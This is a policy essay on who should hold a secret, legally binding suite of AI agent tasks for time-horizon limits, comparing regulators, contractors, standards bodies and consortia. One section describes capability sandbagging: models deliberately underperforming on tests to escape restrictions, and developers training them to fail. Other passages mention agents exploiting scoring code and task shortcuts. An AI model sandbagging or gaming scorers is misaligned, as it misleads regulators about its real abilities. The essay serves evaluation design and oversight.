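# Who should build and hold a legally binding AI task suite

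## What a binding task suite is and what holding it involves

A binding task suite is a set of secret tasks that a public authority uses to test AI systems, with results that have direct legal effect. The idea comes from proposals to restrict AI systems based on the length of the tasks they can complete without supervision. Under such a rule, a company whose system could finish work that takes a skilled person, say, forty hours might need a licence, or might be unable to release the system at all. Researchers already publish measurements of this kind, called time horizons. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Time horizons are currently research statistics with no legal effect.

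If a legislature gave the number legal force, someone would have to write the tasks, keep them from the developers (the companies whose systems are under test), run the tests and take responsibility for the result. Four kinds of body could serve as custodian, which means holding the secret tasks and controlling access to them. A regulator could do the work with its own staff or contract it to evaluation organizations, which are non-profit or commercial testers outside the developers. Standards bodies could do it, as they have for many other technical tests. Several countries could also pool their safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced AI systems, usually without regulatory powers. The choice depends on what a custodian has to do, which in turn depends on how the measurement works.

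### Measuring a time horizon

The method comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit evaluation organization. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, ranging from single steps that take a programmer a few seconds to software projects of up to 30 hours. Professionals with an average of about five years' experience then attempted most of the tasks while being timed, making more than 800 attempts that took 2,529 hours in total. Each task's official length was the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts. The team estimated the lengths of the 21 tasks for which it had no human times.

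AI agents (language models connected to software that lets them use tools and act over many steps) then attempted each task about eight times. Scoring code marked each attempt as a success or a failure, and the researchers fitted one curve per agent:

p(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here t is the task's human time, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. The fitting procedure chooses h and β to match the agent's record. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the predicted success rate is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.

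An invented agent shows the arithmetic. It attempts four tasks, eight times each.

| Human time for the task | Successes out of 8 |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 7 |
| 1 hour | 6 |
| 4 hours | 2 |
| 16 hours | 1 |

The best-fitting curve crosses 50% at two hours, although no task in the set takes two hours. It crosses 80% at about 32 minutes. If the agent had succeeded at the one-hour task four times instead of six, the refitted 50% horizon would be about 80 minutes. Changing two results out of 32 would therefore cut the score by a third, and the agent would fall below a legal limit set at 90 minutes.

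A real suite has over a hundred tasks, so a couple of runs affect the result far less. But Kwa and colleagues still reported wide error bars for every model, because tasks that take humans the same time differ greatly in how hard they are for AI systems. They were more confident in the trend across models than in any one model's horizon. This is awkward for a licensing rule, which depends on a single model's horizon rather than the trend.

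The number is also easy to misread. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than a person would, so the number does not measure how long an agent can run by itself. A two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance on each two-hour task either. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated results page, gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and horizons in other fields can be very different.

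The choice of human baseline matters at least as much. Kwa's team found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own code as the code's maintainers did. Requiring an 80% success rate instead of 50% shortened models' time horizons by a factor of four to six. A statutory threshold of "forty hours" is therefore largely undefined until someone also specifies the success rate, the field of work and the kind of person whose time is measured.

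### What changes when the score is binding

A test score is binding when it alone triggers a legal consequence, such as a licensing requirement or a ban. If an official weighs the score alongside other evidence, it is not binding, however much it influences the decision.

Developers ordinarily want high scores because high scores sell products, but a rule that restricts systems above a certain horizon gives them a reason to want low scores. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) describes "capability sandbagging", in which a model, acting strategically by itself, deliberately underperforms on a test to avoid restrictions. Such a model could fall below regulatory capability thresholds. One warning sign is sound reasoning followed by a wrong final answer. A developer could also train a model to underperform. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the UK government's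 AI Security Institute (AISI), raises the concern that systems "might be manipulated to fail specific evaluation tasks".

A binding task suite must be kept secret because a developer that knows the tasks in advance can make its system fail them while leaving it strong elsewhere, a risk that ordinary benchmarks do not share. Without that knowledge, a developer seeking a low score could weaken the system at everything, but the system would then be worth little. If it instead had the system underperform only when tested, customers would soon notice the gap between the score and the system's everyday work. Secrecy also guards against accidental leaks. If the tasks end up in training data, the system may reproduce remembered answers and score above its real ability. The regulator therefore needs the tasks sealed, meaning undisclosed to developers and the public while in use, and an honest developer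 has an interest in this too.

When results are binding, testers also can't count as much on companies' cooperation. To measure a system's full ability, testers have to choose suitable tools and adjust its instructions, and AISI wanted regular technical discussions with the company staff who know the model best. Those staff would be helping to raise a score that could shut their employer out of a market. A binding regime would have to compel some of this help or test well without it.

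Errors have more serious consequences when a suite is binding. On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected its measurements. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had moved to a larger suite and re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had scored before; the new figures differed somewhat but generally stayed within the old confidence intervals. A research group can publish revisions like these and move on. Had the scores been binding, a wrong number might have kept a model close to the limit off the market for months, or left it on the market when it should have been barred. Even an evaluation without errors involves discretion. METR's staff restart failed runs, repair faulty tasks and rescore attempts in which an agent appears to have exploited the scoring code, and a developer's lawyers could contest any of these decisions.

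Before February 2025, AISI published its view that the science was too young for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe. Testing has developed a good deal since, and a binding horizon would certify only a performance level on a defined set of tasks, which is narrower than safety. But METR marks its own measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with the current suite, which has too few long tasks, so there would be no reliable way to measure compliance with a forty-hour limit enacted today.

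### The jobs inside custody

Holding the suite involves eight jobs, and each gives the people who do it different access to the secret.

| Function | The work | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Specify | Fix the field, success rate, reference workers and method | Little, since most of this can be public |
| Write | Build the tasks, their computer environments and scoring code | Whole tasks, with their answers |
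| Time | Have skilled people attempt the tasks | Instructions and environments |
| Store | Guard the tasks and control access | The entire suite in one place |
| Run | Put the developer's system through the tasks | Tasks to the machines hosting the system; an unreleased system to the tester |
| Score | Mark the attempts and review suspicious ones | Answers, scoring code and full records of attempts |
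| Certify | Declare the official result and defend it | The score, and possibly the tasks if the developer appeals |
| Replace | Retire old tasks and bring in new ones | Which tasks no longer work and what will follow them |

Timing how long people take on the tasks exposes the tasks to them, which is easy to overlook. Kwa and colleagues recorded 558 human attempts at their longer tasks, and a person who has spent a working day on a problem will remember it. A custodian can withhold the scoring code from these people but has to show them the problem.

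Running the tests is the only job that necessarily exposes the secret tasks to the system under test, which often sits on the developer's own servers. METR will use an outside host for an openly available model only if the host retains no data from its private tasks, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) has asked developers for guarantees against logging. The tester also holds the developer's secrets. AISI limits each group of staff to the information its role requires, and gives code names to companies and individual testing exercises. Both METR and AISI use one set of tasks to adjust the tools around a model and another for the final measurement. METR's final measurement involves six runs per task, around a thousand in all, and its whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

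Some jobs are easy to separate. In an uncontested case, whoever certifies a score can sign it without having read any of the tasks. AISI's practice of approving its methods and a draft report before it receives the model would help, since a certifier could check afterwards that the testers had kept to the plan. Writing tasks and running them are harder to separate. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) note in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that the boundary between developing and conducting evaluations sometimes blurs. METR's mid-evaluation repairs are a good example, because someone at the test site must know a task well enough to tell whether it is broken or just hard.

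The four custodian options assign these eight jobs differently. An in-house regulator does all of them. Under contracting, the regulator specifies and certifies, and an evaluation organization does most or all of the jobs in between. A standards body would write the specification and the rules for competent testing, and approved laboratories would run and score the tests. Either the standards body or someone else could hold the tasks. In a consortium, safety institutes would share the writing, timing and replacement of tasks, which could be stored at one site or spread among members. Each government would still have to give the score legal effect under its own law. Thurnherr and colleagues' classification also includes evaluations that AI companies develop themselves, but that option is unavailable for a sealed suite because the custodian must keep the tasks from the developer.

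### How near existing law comes

Of the European Union's laws, the AI Act comes closest to a binding task suite. It places additional duties, including risk management, on providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". Under *Article 51*, the European Commission's official text as amended to July 2026, a model can enter this class if technical tools, "including indicators and benchmarks", show that it has high-impact capabilities. The Commission can also decide that a model's capabilities or impact are equivalent, taking into account criteria in Annex XIII. Commission guidance adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive" under point (e) of that annex.

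A time horizon could plausibly count as evidence on either route, but it would not be decisive by itself. Under the European Commission's *Recital 111*, a decision to designate a model rests on an overall assessment of the annex's criteria, which also include the size and quality of the training data.

The one number in Article 51 with automatic effect is a compute threshold. A model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. A developer can count these from its own records, and the count involves no secret. A horizon threshold would need a custodian, and the Act does not provide for one. However, the Commission can amend the thresholds and supplement the benchmarks through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, which looks like the most likely way for a horizon to enter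 EU law. One study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the Commission's research centre, proposes combining results from many existing benchmarks into a few capability measures, without a purpose-built sealed suite.

The Commission can also test models. Under *Article 92* of the AI Act, its AI Office may evaluate a model to check compliance or investigate systemic risks. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the work, and a provider that refuses access faces fines. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure. Access may extend to the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The Commission can require a provider to switch off logging that would record the tests, which would help a custodian keep its tasks secret. In urgent cases it can keep a model off the market,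 but this requires a preliminary finding that the provider has infringed the Act, not just a test score.

These powers have applied to general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 29 August, some of them about independent external evaluations. The Office would go further if it evaluated a model itself. In July it also consulted testing experts on how to rate outside evaluators for qualification and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The EU is assembling several parts of a custody regime, but it has no fixed suite or pass mark, and none of these provisions requires a developer to reach a set score on a sealed set of agent tasks.

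### Five tests for a custodian

There is no working example to copy, so the case for each custodian has to rest on how well it would do the eight jobs under legal pressure. Five questions are relevant to that.

- Capacity: can the custodian recruit and keep people able to build, time and run tasks that are hard enough for the newest systems?
- Continuity: would the suite, and the knowledge of how to use it, survive a budget cut, a change of government or the end of a contract?
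- Conflicts of interest: does anyone who writes, runs or scores the tasks stand to gain from a higher or a lower result?
- Legal accountability: does the body that declares the score have lawful authority to do so, and can those it harms challenge it and obtain a remedy?
- Leaks: by how many routes could sealed tasks, answers or scoring code reach a developer, its training data or the system under test?

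## The case for a regulator that builds and holds the suite itself

The regulator's own staff would do all eight jobs of custody, from writing the tasks to defending the score in court. The best argument for this is that a state body has a duty to the public, can grant people security clearances, and can be given the legal power to demand access to an unreleased system. A single organization would also be accountable for a result that could keep a product off the market.

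### What a state body brings

A regulator's staff earn the same salary whether a system scores above or below the limit. Testers whom the developer picks and pays are less independent. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) draws on research suggesting that auditors in other fields tend to be lenient when the company they inspect chooses them, so that it will choose them again.

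Security clearances matter because some tasks would be dangerous to publish. A long cybersecurity task may include a realistic weakness in a common kind of software, and its answer may be a working attack. Governments already vet staff who handle such material and prosecute those who disclose it. Contractors can also work under clearances, but only the state can grant them.

A statute can also compel a developer to give the access needed for testing, as the EU's AI Act already does for general-purpose models. But the Act lets the European Commission use outside experts, so a legislature could give a regulator the power to compel access without requiring it to do the testing itself.

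One argument for a single body is that it can be held to account when a developer disputes a score. Suppose the legal limit is 40 hours and a system scores 42. The developer complains that three tasks were broken and that the testers changed a fourth halfway through. If one organization wrote, ran and repaired the tasks, it has all the records and must defend its work. If three organizations shared the work, the writers could blame the testers' set-up, the testers could blame the tasks, and the official who signed the score could claim to have relied on both.

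Running tests also teaches a regulator what the tests can detect. Stein and colleagues recommend that governments build expertise by auditing advanced AI themselves, partly because private firms do not always share what they learn from inside access. They found that public bodies in aviation, medical products and some areas of cybersecurity used years of access to write more standardized guidelines, and that private auditors then took over some of the work. An AI regulator could likewise start by testing in-house and contract work out once the method had settled.

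### Who inspects in nine other industries

Stein and colleagues studied nine auditing regimes to see who does the auditing and what might explain the differences. Eight are American and cover civil aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, credit ratings of securities, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, defence contractors and power grids. The ninth is the EU's regime for large online platforms. For each regime, the researchers recorded who developed the audit method, who collected the evidence and who judged it.

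They then rated every industry low, medium or high on seven factors, using a rough stand-in for each. Four of the factors make up what they call criticality:

- possible harm to outsiders, based on a national risk register;
- uncertainty about the risk, based on the length of the relevant international standards and the share still in draft;
- the cost of verification, based on how invasive the test procedure is;
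- the sensitivity of the information, based on the strictest confidentiality rule in government documents.

The other three are market size and concentration, the scarcity of the auditors' skills (judged by salaries), and public attention (judged by news search results). The criticality ratings were as follows.

| Industry | Harm to outsiders | Uncertainty | Cost of verification | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
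| Nuclear cybersecurity | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Civil aircraft | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Medical software | High | Medium | High | Low |
| Power grid cybersecurity | High | Low | Low | High |
| Defence contractor cybersecurity | Medium | Low | Low | High |
| Large online platforms | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Radio devices | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| Credit ratings of securities | Low | Medium | Low | Medium |
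| Company accounts | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Advanced AI | Low or high, depending on how the industry develops | High, possibly medium | Medium, possibly high | Low, possibly high |

Public bodies did more of the auditing in highly critical industries dominated by a few firms. In aviation, they are heavily involved in developing the audit method, collecting the evidence and judging it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body only checks the auditors.

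The need for secrecy, by itself, predicts little about whether a regulator or private auditors will do the assessing. Radio devices have the same top rating for information sensitivity as nuclear plants, because export controls apply to the information, yet private auditors assess them. (The researchers' main text describes this information as less sensitive, which doesn't fit their own rating.) Medical software has the lowest rating, yet the US Food and Drug Administration assesses it directly. The pattern holds for the four factors taken together, so a regulator can't justify building and holding the task suite by the need for secrecy alone.

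From these cases Stein and colleagues derived a three-step logic for governments deciding who should audit:

1. Judge how critical the audit is. If harm, uncertainty, verification cost and secrecy are high, the auditor should be a public body or someone a public body appoints. Auditors selected by the company are acceptable only when people understand the risks well and the procedure is standardized.
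2. Consider efficiency. This depends on how many audits there will be, how rare the necessary skills are, and who has or could build the staff and access. Private firms can take on a large volume of audits that involve no sensitive information.
3. Choose the type of auditor whose independence, resources, skills and access best fit those needs.

The study describes who audits but does not measure which arrangement works. It assumes, following a theory from institutional economics, that oversight is effective when the auditor's characteristics match the conditions of the industry, and it does not claim to establish a causal link. An industry that ended up with the wrong kind of auditor for political reasons would still count towards the pattern. The comparison is therefore good evidence that heavy public involvement is normal where the stakes are high, but it doesn't show whether aircraft are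 safer because of it.

### Where a sealed agent suite falls

For AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in tests that concern critical risks, involve sensitive information and need more than ordinary access to a model. Private evaluators under public oversight could take on governance checks, most security audits and black-box benchmarks, in which the tester sees only a model's inputs and outputs.

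Measuring time horizons requires "extensive tooling" built on top of the model. Stein and colleagues group tests that use such tooling with tests that examine a model's internals, and separate both from black-box benchmarks, which in their study are mostly sets of questions that a model answers in one go. A time-horizon suite does resemble those benchmarks in that it has fixed tasks and scoring code, and nobody has to examine the model's internals. But the study's appendix lists METR's autonomy evaluations among the tests that need the highest level of access.

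Their reasons for giving benchmarks to a private market do not apply to a sealed suite either. They argue that benchmarks rarely involve highly sensitive information and could benefit from competition among testers. A sealed suite is sensitive by design, and competition would mean showing it to more people.

The other criteria mostly point towards the state as well. A legislature would hardly restrict systems by time horizon unless it feared serious harm. Verification is expensive because each measurement needs many runs. Only a few developers build the most capable systems, so a public body might manage the audits, though Stein and colleagues estimate that it would need hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction as large as the United States. They rated the sensitivity of AI information "low" in 2024, when few legal restrictions applied. The US government has since created a classified benchmark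 for cyber capabilities, which would earn the top rating by the same measure.

By these criteria, a sealed and binding agent suite should be a public responsibility, but they don't establish that the regulator should build and hold it itself. Stein and colleagues consider outside specialists suitable for critical audits if a public body appoints them, and suggest teams that combine officials, appointed experts and senior people from the developer. Their reasoning counts strongly against testers chosen by the developer, but it doesn't show whether civil servants or a contractor chosen by the government would be better. A sealed suite would rule out the mixed teams, because they include people from the developer.

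### Hidden tests that governments already run

The nearest precedent for a secret test held by a government is the face-recognition testing at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement laboratory. NIST invites companies to submit their software and runs it on its own computers, using photographs the companies never receive. For *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (2019), Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka tested 189 algorithms on about 18 million photographs of 8.5 million people. The photographs came from government collections such as visa applications and police mugshots, which a private laboratory would have struggled to obtain.

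NIST has shown that one public body can store, run and score a hidden test over many years. But it publishes the results without setting a pass mark, so vendors just want to score well. Its method also requires vendors to send it their software. To do the same, an AI regulator would have to obtain the model's weights, which are among the developer's most valuable secrets, and have enough specialized hardware to run them.

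China has a test with legal force. Before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion, companies must complete a safety assessment and register the service with the authorities. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in effect since November 2025, sets the basic safety requirements. It builds on a 2024 technical document, TC260-003, under which the provider writes its own bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The company holds these questions, so it can see them before the test.

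Chinese officials hold some test questions for AI models themselves. According to the Financial Times' *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (2024), local offices of the Cyberspace Administration of China put batches of questions to each model, many on politically sensitive subjects. An employee of one company that failed its first attempt said the reason was unclear, and that the company passed after months of guessing and adjusting. This is probably the closest existing case of a secret in-house test that can keep an AI product off the market. However, it mainly checks what a chatbot is willing to say, and such questions are far easier to write and mark than a forty-hour task for an agent.

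In the United States, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 assigned national security agencies to build the classified cyber benchmark. A model that reaches the classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Participation is voluntary, and the designation only leads the government to ask participating developers for up to 30 days' access before they release the model to selected "trusted partners".

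Even so, one criticism of the arrangement applies to any in-house custodian. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside experts to catch errors. She proposes federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers for money. The agencies would still make the final decision. Liu accepts that the extra step would take time and resources, but she considers this manageable.

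On 4 August 2026 Axios reported that the White House would not publish its updated framework for voluntary testing. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that outsiders could not know which companies the framework covered, what criteria applied or whether the evaluators were competent, and that approvals could look like cronyism. Cato accepts that the government should withhold details that would help an attacker. A regulator with a sealed suite could answer much of this criticism by publishing the limit, the success rate, the testing rules and the scores. Only the tasks, their answers and the scoring code have to stay secret.

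### AISI's missing powers and what MPs proposed

The UK's AISI shows what government staff can do without legal powers. It has more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column recommending the institute as a model. Some came from the leading developers, and many took a pay cut to join. They work under strict non-disclosure agreements, and the institute has no commercial conflicts of interest. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in its tests of unreleased models. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators use its testing software, Inspect. This suggests that a government can assemble a capable testing team if it pays for one.

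But AISI cannot make a company hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it relies on developers' goodwill and its access was in doubt for 17 days in autumn 2026. By October it was again testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, under voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. No other British authority can compel access either. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of MPs and peers, found that regulators have no powers to test AI systems before release or to block those with unacceptable risks, as ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports.

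Governments have come close to changing this. In January 2025, ministers promised to put the institute on a statutory footing, although the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025) describes the aim as strengthening its voluntary work with developers. Nearly two years later, in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the Prime Minister was still offering companies AISI's help with independent evaluation.

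MPs had called for compulsion two weeks earlier. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identifies ten gaps in the UK's safeguards, including the lack of statutory powers for model access and of independent verification of developers' safety claims. The Committee stresses that AISI "is not a regulator" and argues that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee access to a model before release, or action when the company and the public testers disagree about the model's safety.

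The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that developers told MPs they would not release unsafe models, but the evidence showed that companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. The Committee wants developers of designated high-risk systems to substantiate their safety claims and give independent evaluators "meaningful access". Material changes in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would require reassessment. A new statutory regulator could require independent verification, pause high-risk training, delay or prohibit release, and suspend services whose risks nobody can control.

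These proposals would create the legal powers that AISI lacks but give them to a different organization. Ministers answerable to Parliament would decide which risks society should accept, AISI would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the rules. Under this scheme, AISI could hold a sealed suite and the regulator could act on the scores. This would keep all the work in public hands and separate testing from enforcement, reducing the concentration of authority that Liu criticizes at the NSA. However, a developer disputing a score would have to deal with two bodies. The Joint Committee on Human Rights instead recommends a single independent oversight body with power to impose sanctions, which would suit a fully in-house suite better.

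The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also wants firms, the public and Parliament to know who sets the limits, what evidence they are based on, and what right there is to challenge them. A developer challenging a binding score would very likely ask to see the tasks.

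## The case for contracted evaluation organizations

Most of the people who have built task suites for AI agents work outside government, with the UK's AISI as the main exception. They include researchers at METR, at commercial evaluators, and at SecureBio, a biosecurity organization that runs its own agent tests, including one in which the system designs proteins with specialized biology software. A regulator could try to hire these people, or pay their employers to do the work while it set the rules and approved the result.

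The skill is scarce because a good task is hard to write. Irregular's *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites*, guidance from a commercial evaluator, asks for high confidence that no solution is easier than the intended one. In a time-horizon suite, an overlooked shortcut distorts the score directly. If a forty-hour task accidentally includes a file with most of the answer, a system that finds the file gets credit for forty hours of work after doing only a small part of it. Task writers who have watched many agents attempt tasks are more likely to catch such shortcuts.

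Contracting can also be faster than hiring. Thurnherr and colleagues describe government agencies as cautious with public money and slow to build capacity in new fields, while private firms can take risks on specialized skills. An organization that already has staff and tasks can start as soon as it has a contract and access to a model. In April 2026, for example, SecureBio ran both its question sets and its agent tests in the eight days it had access to pre-release versions of one model, although it found the agent results less conclusive.

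Competing contractors also have a commercial reason to look for each other's mistakes, which nobody has when a regulator builds its own suite. With two contractors, an agency could have each review a sample of the other's tasks, or have one repeat the other's runs on any system that scores near the legal limit. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, reports that repeat testing often exposes problems such as coding errors, biased scoring or a model's sensitivity to small changes in its instructions. A contractor hoping to win more of the work has good reason to report such faults but also some reason to exaggerate them, so the agency needs staff who can judge its reports.

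But there are few competitors to choose from. The Forum says that few outside organizations can assess the most advanced models rigorously and securely. Its members have an interest in the matter because they are the companies being tested, but evaluators describe their own field in similar terms. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Shea Brown, who runs the audit firm BABL AI, says that clients cannot tell which firms can do the work, and that agents are the hardest systems to test. An agency seeking bids to write forty-hour tasks might find only two or three credible bidders.

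### Choosing who develops an evaluation

Thurnherr and colleagues set out four ways for governments to get evaluations developed:

- A safety institute or similar public body does all the work. This protects information, keeps developers at a distance and allows the use of classified material. It is expensive, however, and does nothing to help other evaluators grow.
- A public body works jointly with contracted experts. The government gains specialist skills, can oversee the work easily and can still use classified material, but coordination adds to the cost.
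- Outside organizations work independently with grants from public bodies, foundations or AI companies. They can experiment and repeat one another's work, but the government has less control over quality.
- AI companies develop the evaluations. They have the expertise and can do it cheaply, but they have a conflict of interest.

The memo's abstract mentions nine criteria for choosing among these, but the section that explains them lists eight, four about the risk and four about the method. A government first uses them to decide who can develop a given evaluation. It then asks which of those candidates would be quickest and which are independent enough. If a candidate's interests differ from the public's, the government also asks whether, and how soon, it could detect a defective evaluation.

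The criteria apply to a binding agent suite as follows.

1. Expertise in the risk. The writers need experience of long projects in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which is most common in the private sector. Thurnherr and colleagues accept that a public body with enough money can build expertise over time.
2. Sensitive information. Hiding tasks from developers is different from classifying them, and most long software tasks involve no state secrets. Some cybersecurity tasks might. Large-scale work with classified material is difficult for private firms and sometimes impossible, so the state would probably have to write those tasks itself.
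3. Urgency. If serious harm could come soon and no adequate test exists, the quickest developer should do the work. A forty-hour limit would create an immediate need for longer tasks, which favours organizations already writing them.
4. Incentives to prevent the risk. Where outside organizations depend on AI companies for repeat business, Thurnherr and colleagues want public bodies to take a bigger part. A contractor could reduce the problem by giving up paid work for developers while it holds the contract.
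5. Access to models. Writers can build tasks without access to the particular system that testers will later put through them, but the testers need it. Developers usually decide who gets access, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models risk losing it or facing legal threats. A contractor acting for the state could rely on the state's powers instead.
6. Cost. If three people each attempted fifty forty-hour tasks, the timing alone would take 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person. An evaluator could normally recover some of this by selling the same tests to other customers, but secrecy rules that out. The state would therefore bear most of the cost whoever did the work.
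7. Expertise in the method. AISI, like the private organizations, has practice in bringing out a model's full ability, so a new regulator would be at a disadvantage but an established safety institute would not.
8. Verifiability and documentation. Agency staff can open a task, run its scoring code and compare the human times, which makes a poor suite easier to detect than poor expert judgement. But outside researchers cannot repeat tests on secret tasks. The contractor would have to document its work well enough for the agency to do so.

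Two of the memo's worked examples are close to this case. For tests of whether a model could give detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, which may need classified information and deep access to the model, the memo recommends in-house development. For cyber misuse tests that need only a model's inputs and outputs, it recommends funding several outside organizations and perhaps also requiring AI companies to develop some of the tests.

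As in the cyber example, most tasks in a binding agent suite need no classified material. But grants would give the agency too little control over a test it must defend in court, and the companies cannot write tasks they must not see. Joint development under contract fits best, with government staff writing any classified tasks. Grants would still suit methods research and public practice tasks.

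The memo covers how evaluations are developed but not what happens to the tasks afterwards. A contract has to specify who stores the tasks, who runs them and who keeps them when the parties stop working together.

### Three contracts and who keeps the tasks

Governments could use three kinds of contract, which place custody in different hands.

| Contract | Who pays | Who holds the tasks | Who owns the tasks when the contract ends |
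|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase: the agency buys the tasks | The agency | The agency | The agency |
| Testing service: the contractor keeps the tasks and sells test runs | The agency | The contractor | The contractor, unless the contract gives the agency a copy or an option to buy |
| Licensing: the state approves verifiers and developers hire them | The developer | The verifier | The verifier |

Under a purchase contract, the agency has to acquire the task instructions, the computer environments, the scoring code, the times humans took to complete the tasks and the records of earlier runs, or it will own a suite that it cannot operate. It also has to make the contractor delete its copies. The people who wrote the tasks will still remember them, but the agency can pass the suite to a new contractor.

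A recent American project shows why ownership has to be explicit. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions about work that could be used for good or harm, such as synthesis procedures. The testing company Scale AI made it with CAISSI, the US government's AI testing center at NIST. The government chose the subject, and experts assembled and reviewed the questions. Scale then tested roughly 30 advanced models. They were generally about 50% accurate, and the best scored about 67%. The models usually answered a question even when they identified a possible harmful use.

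Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the data is "held out", meaning that models have not seen it. Neither FedScoop's article nor Scale AI's partnership announcement identifies who owns or stores the questions. The partners work under a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement, a standard contract for joint research between a US government laboratory and a company. NIST's published general terms for these agreements allow each party to take ownership of the intellectual property its employees create. If the Scale agreement follows those terms, Scale could own the questions its staff wrote. A regulator relying on a similar agreement would need a further clause to secure its right to the tasks.

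DualChem is also weak evidence that contracting is fast. The partnership began in February 2025, and its first benchmark took long enough that the government's center had changed its name twice by the time it appeared. Forty-hour agent tasks would be harder to build than chemistry questions.

A testing-service contract avoids some of this delay because the agency can buy measurements from a suite that already exists. The contractor also has good reason to maintain its tasks, since it will want to sell more runs. The difficulty comes when the agency changes contractors. Suppose the first contractor's suite puts a system at 38 hours, just below a 40-hour limit, and the new contractor's suite puts an updated version at 45. Without the old tasks, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the system and how much from the suite, so the developer would have an obvious ground for appeal.

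The Commission's AI Office has invited tenders for evaluation work. The EU could use either a purchase contract or a testing-service contract when it appoints outside experts under Article 92 of the AI Act. These experts must be independent of AI providers, but Article 92 does not specify who keeps any tests they write, so each contract must do so. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) proposes a body to approve outside evaluators of general-purpose AI, review their fitness periodically and set standards for their conduct. The body would be modelled on the US board that oversees company auditors. It would also audit the AI Office's own evaluations, which would give developers some protection against a poor test commissioned by the regulator.

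### Licensed verifiers in California

California has gone furthest towards the licensing model. Its governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The enacted text, available on the bill-tracking service GovBuddy (*SB 813*, 2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a system for designating "independent verification organizations", or IVOs. Each applicant must show its competence and submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, and these must take account of conflicts of interest, misrepresentations and lapses in cybersecurity.

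Developers may pay the IVOs that assess them reasonable market rates, but payment cannot depend on the result. An IVO must also be free of the developer's control. A companion law, AB 1405, adds rules for all AI auditors. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, was responsible at the developer for the subject of the audit.

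SB 813 does not create a binding test, because no developer has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to release a system in California. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, a court may treat an audit that followed the state's standards as relevant, but not as conclusive. The audits the law defines examine a company's internal controls and processes rather than measuring what its system can do.

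The system could become stricter. SB 813 gave the agency until January 2028 to publish its criteria for IVOs, but Mondaq reports that an executive order of 18 September moved the deadline up to May 2027. The order also called for recommendations on placing IVOs inside the leading AI companies and having them verify the companies' risk assessments.

SB 813 does not address who owns an IVO's benchmarks. The agency might read the application rules as a right to inspect the benchmarks, but nothing in the law gives the state ownership of them or a copy to use later. An IVO may redact its annual reports to protect trade secrets or public safety if it explains the redaction and keeps the full version for five years. If an IVO closed or lost its designation, it would presumably take its benchmarks with it, leaving the state with summaries.

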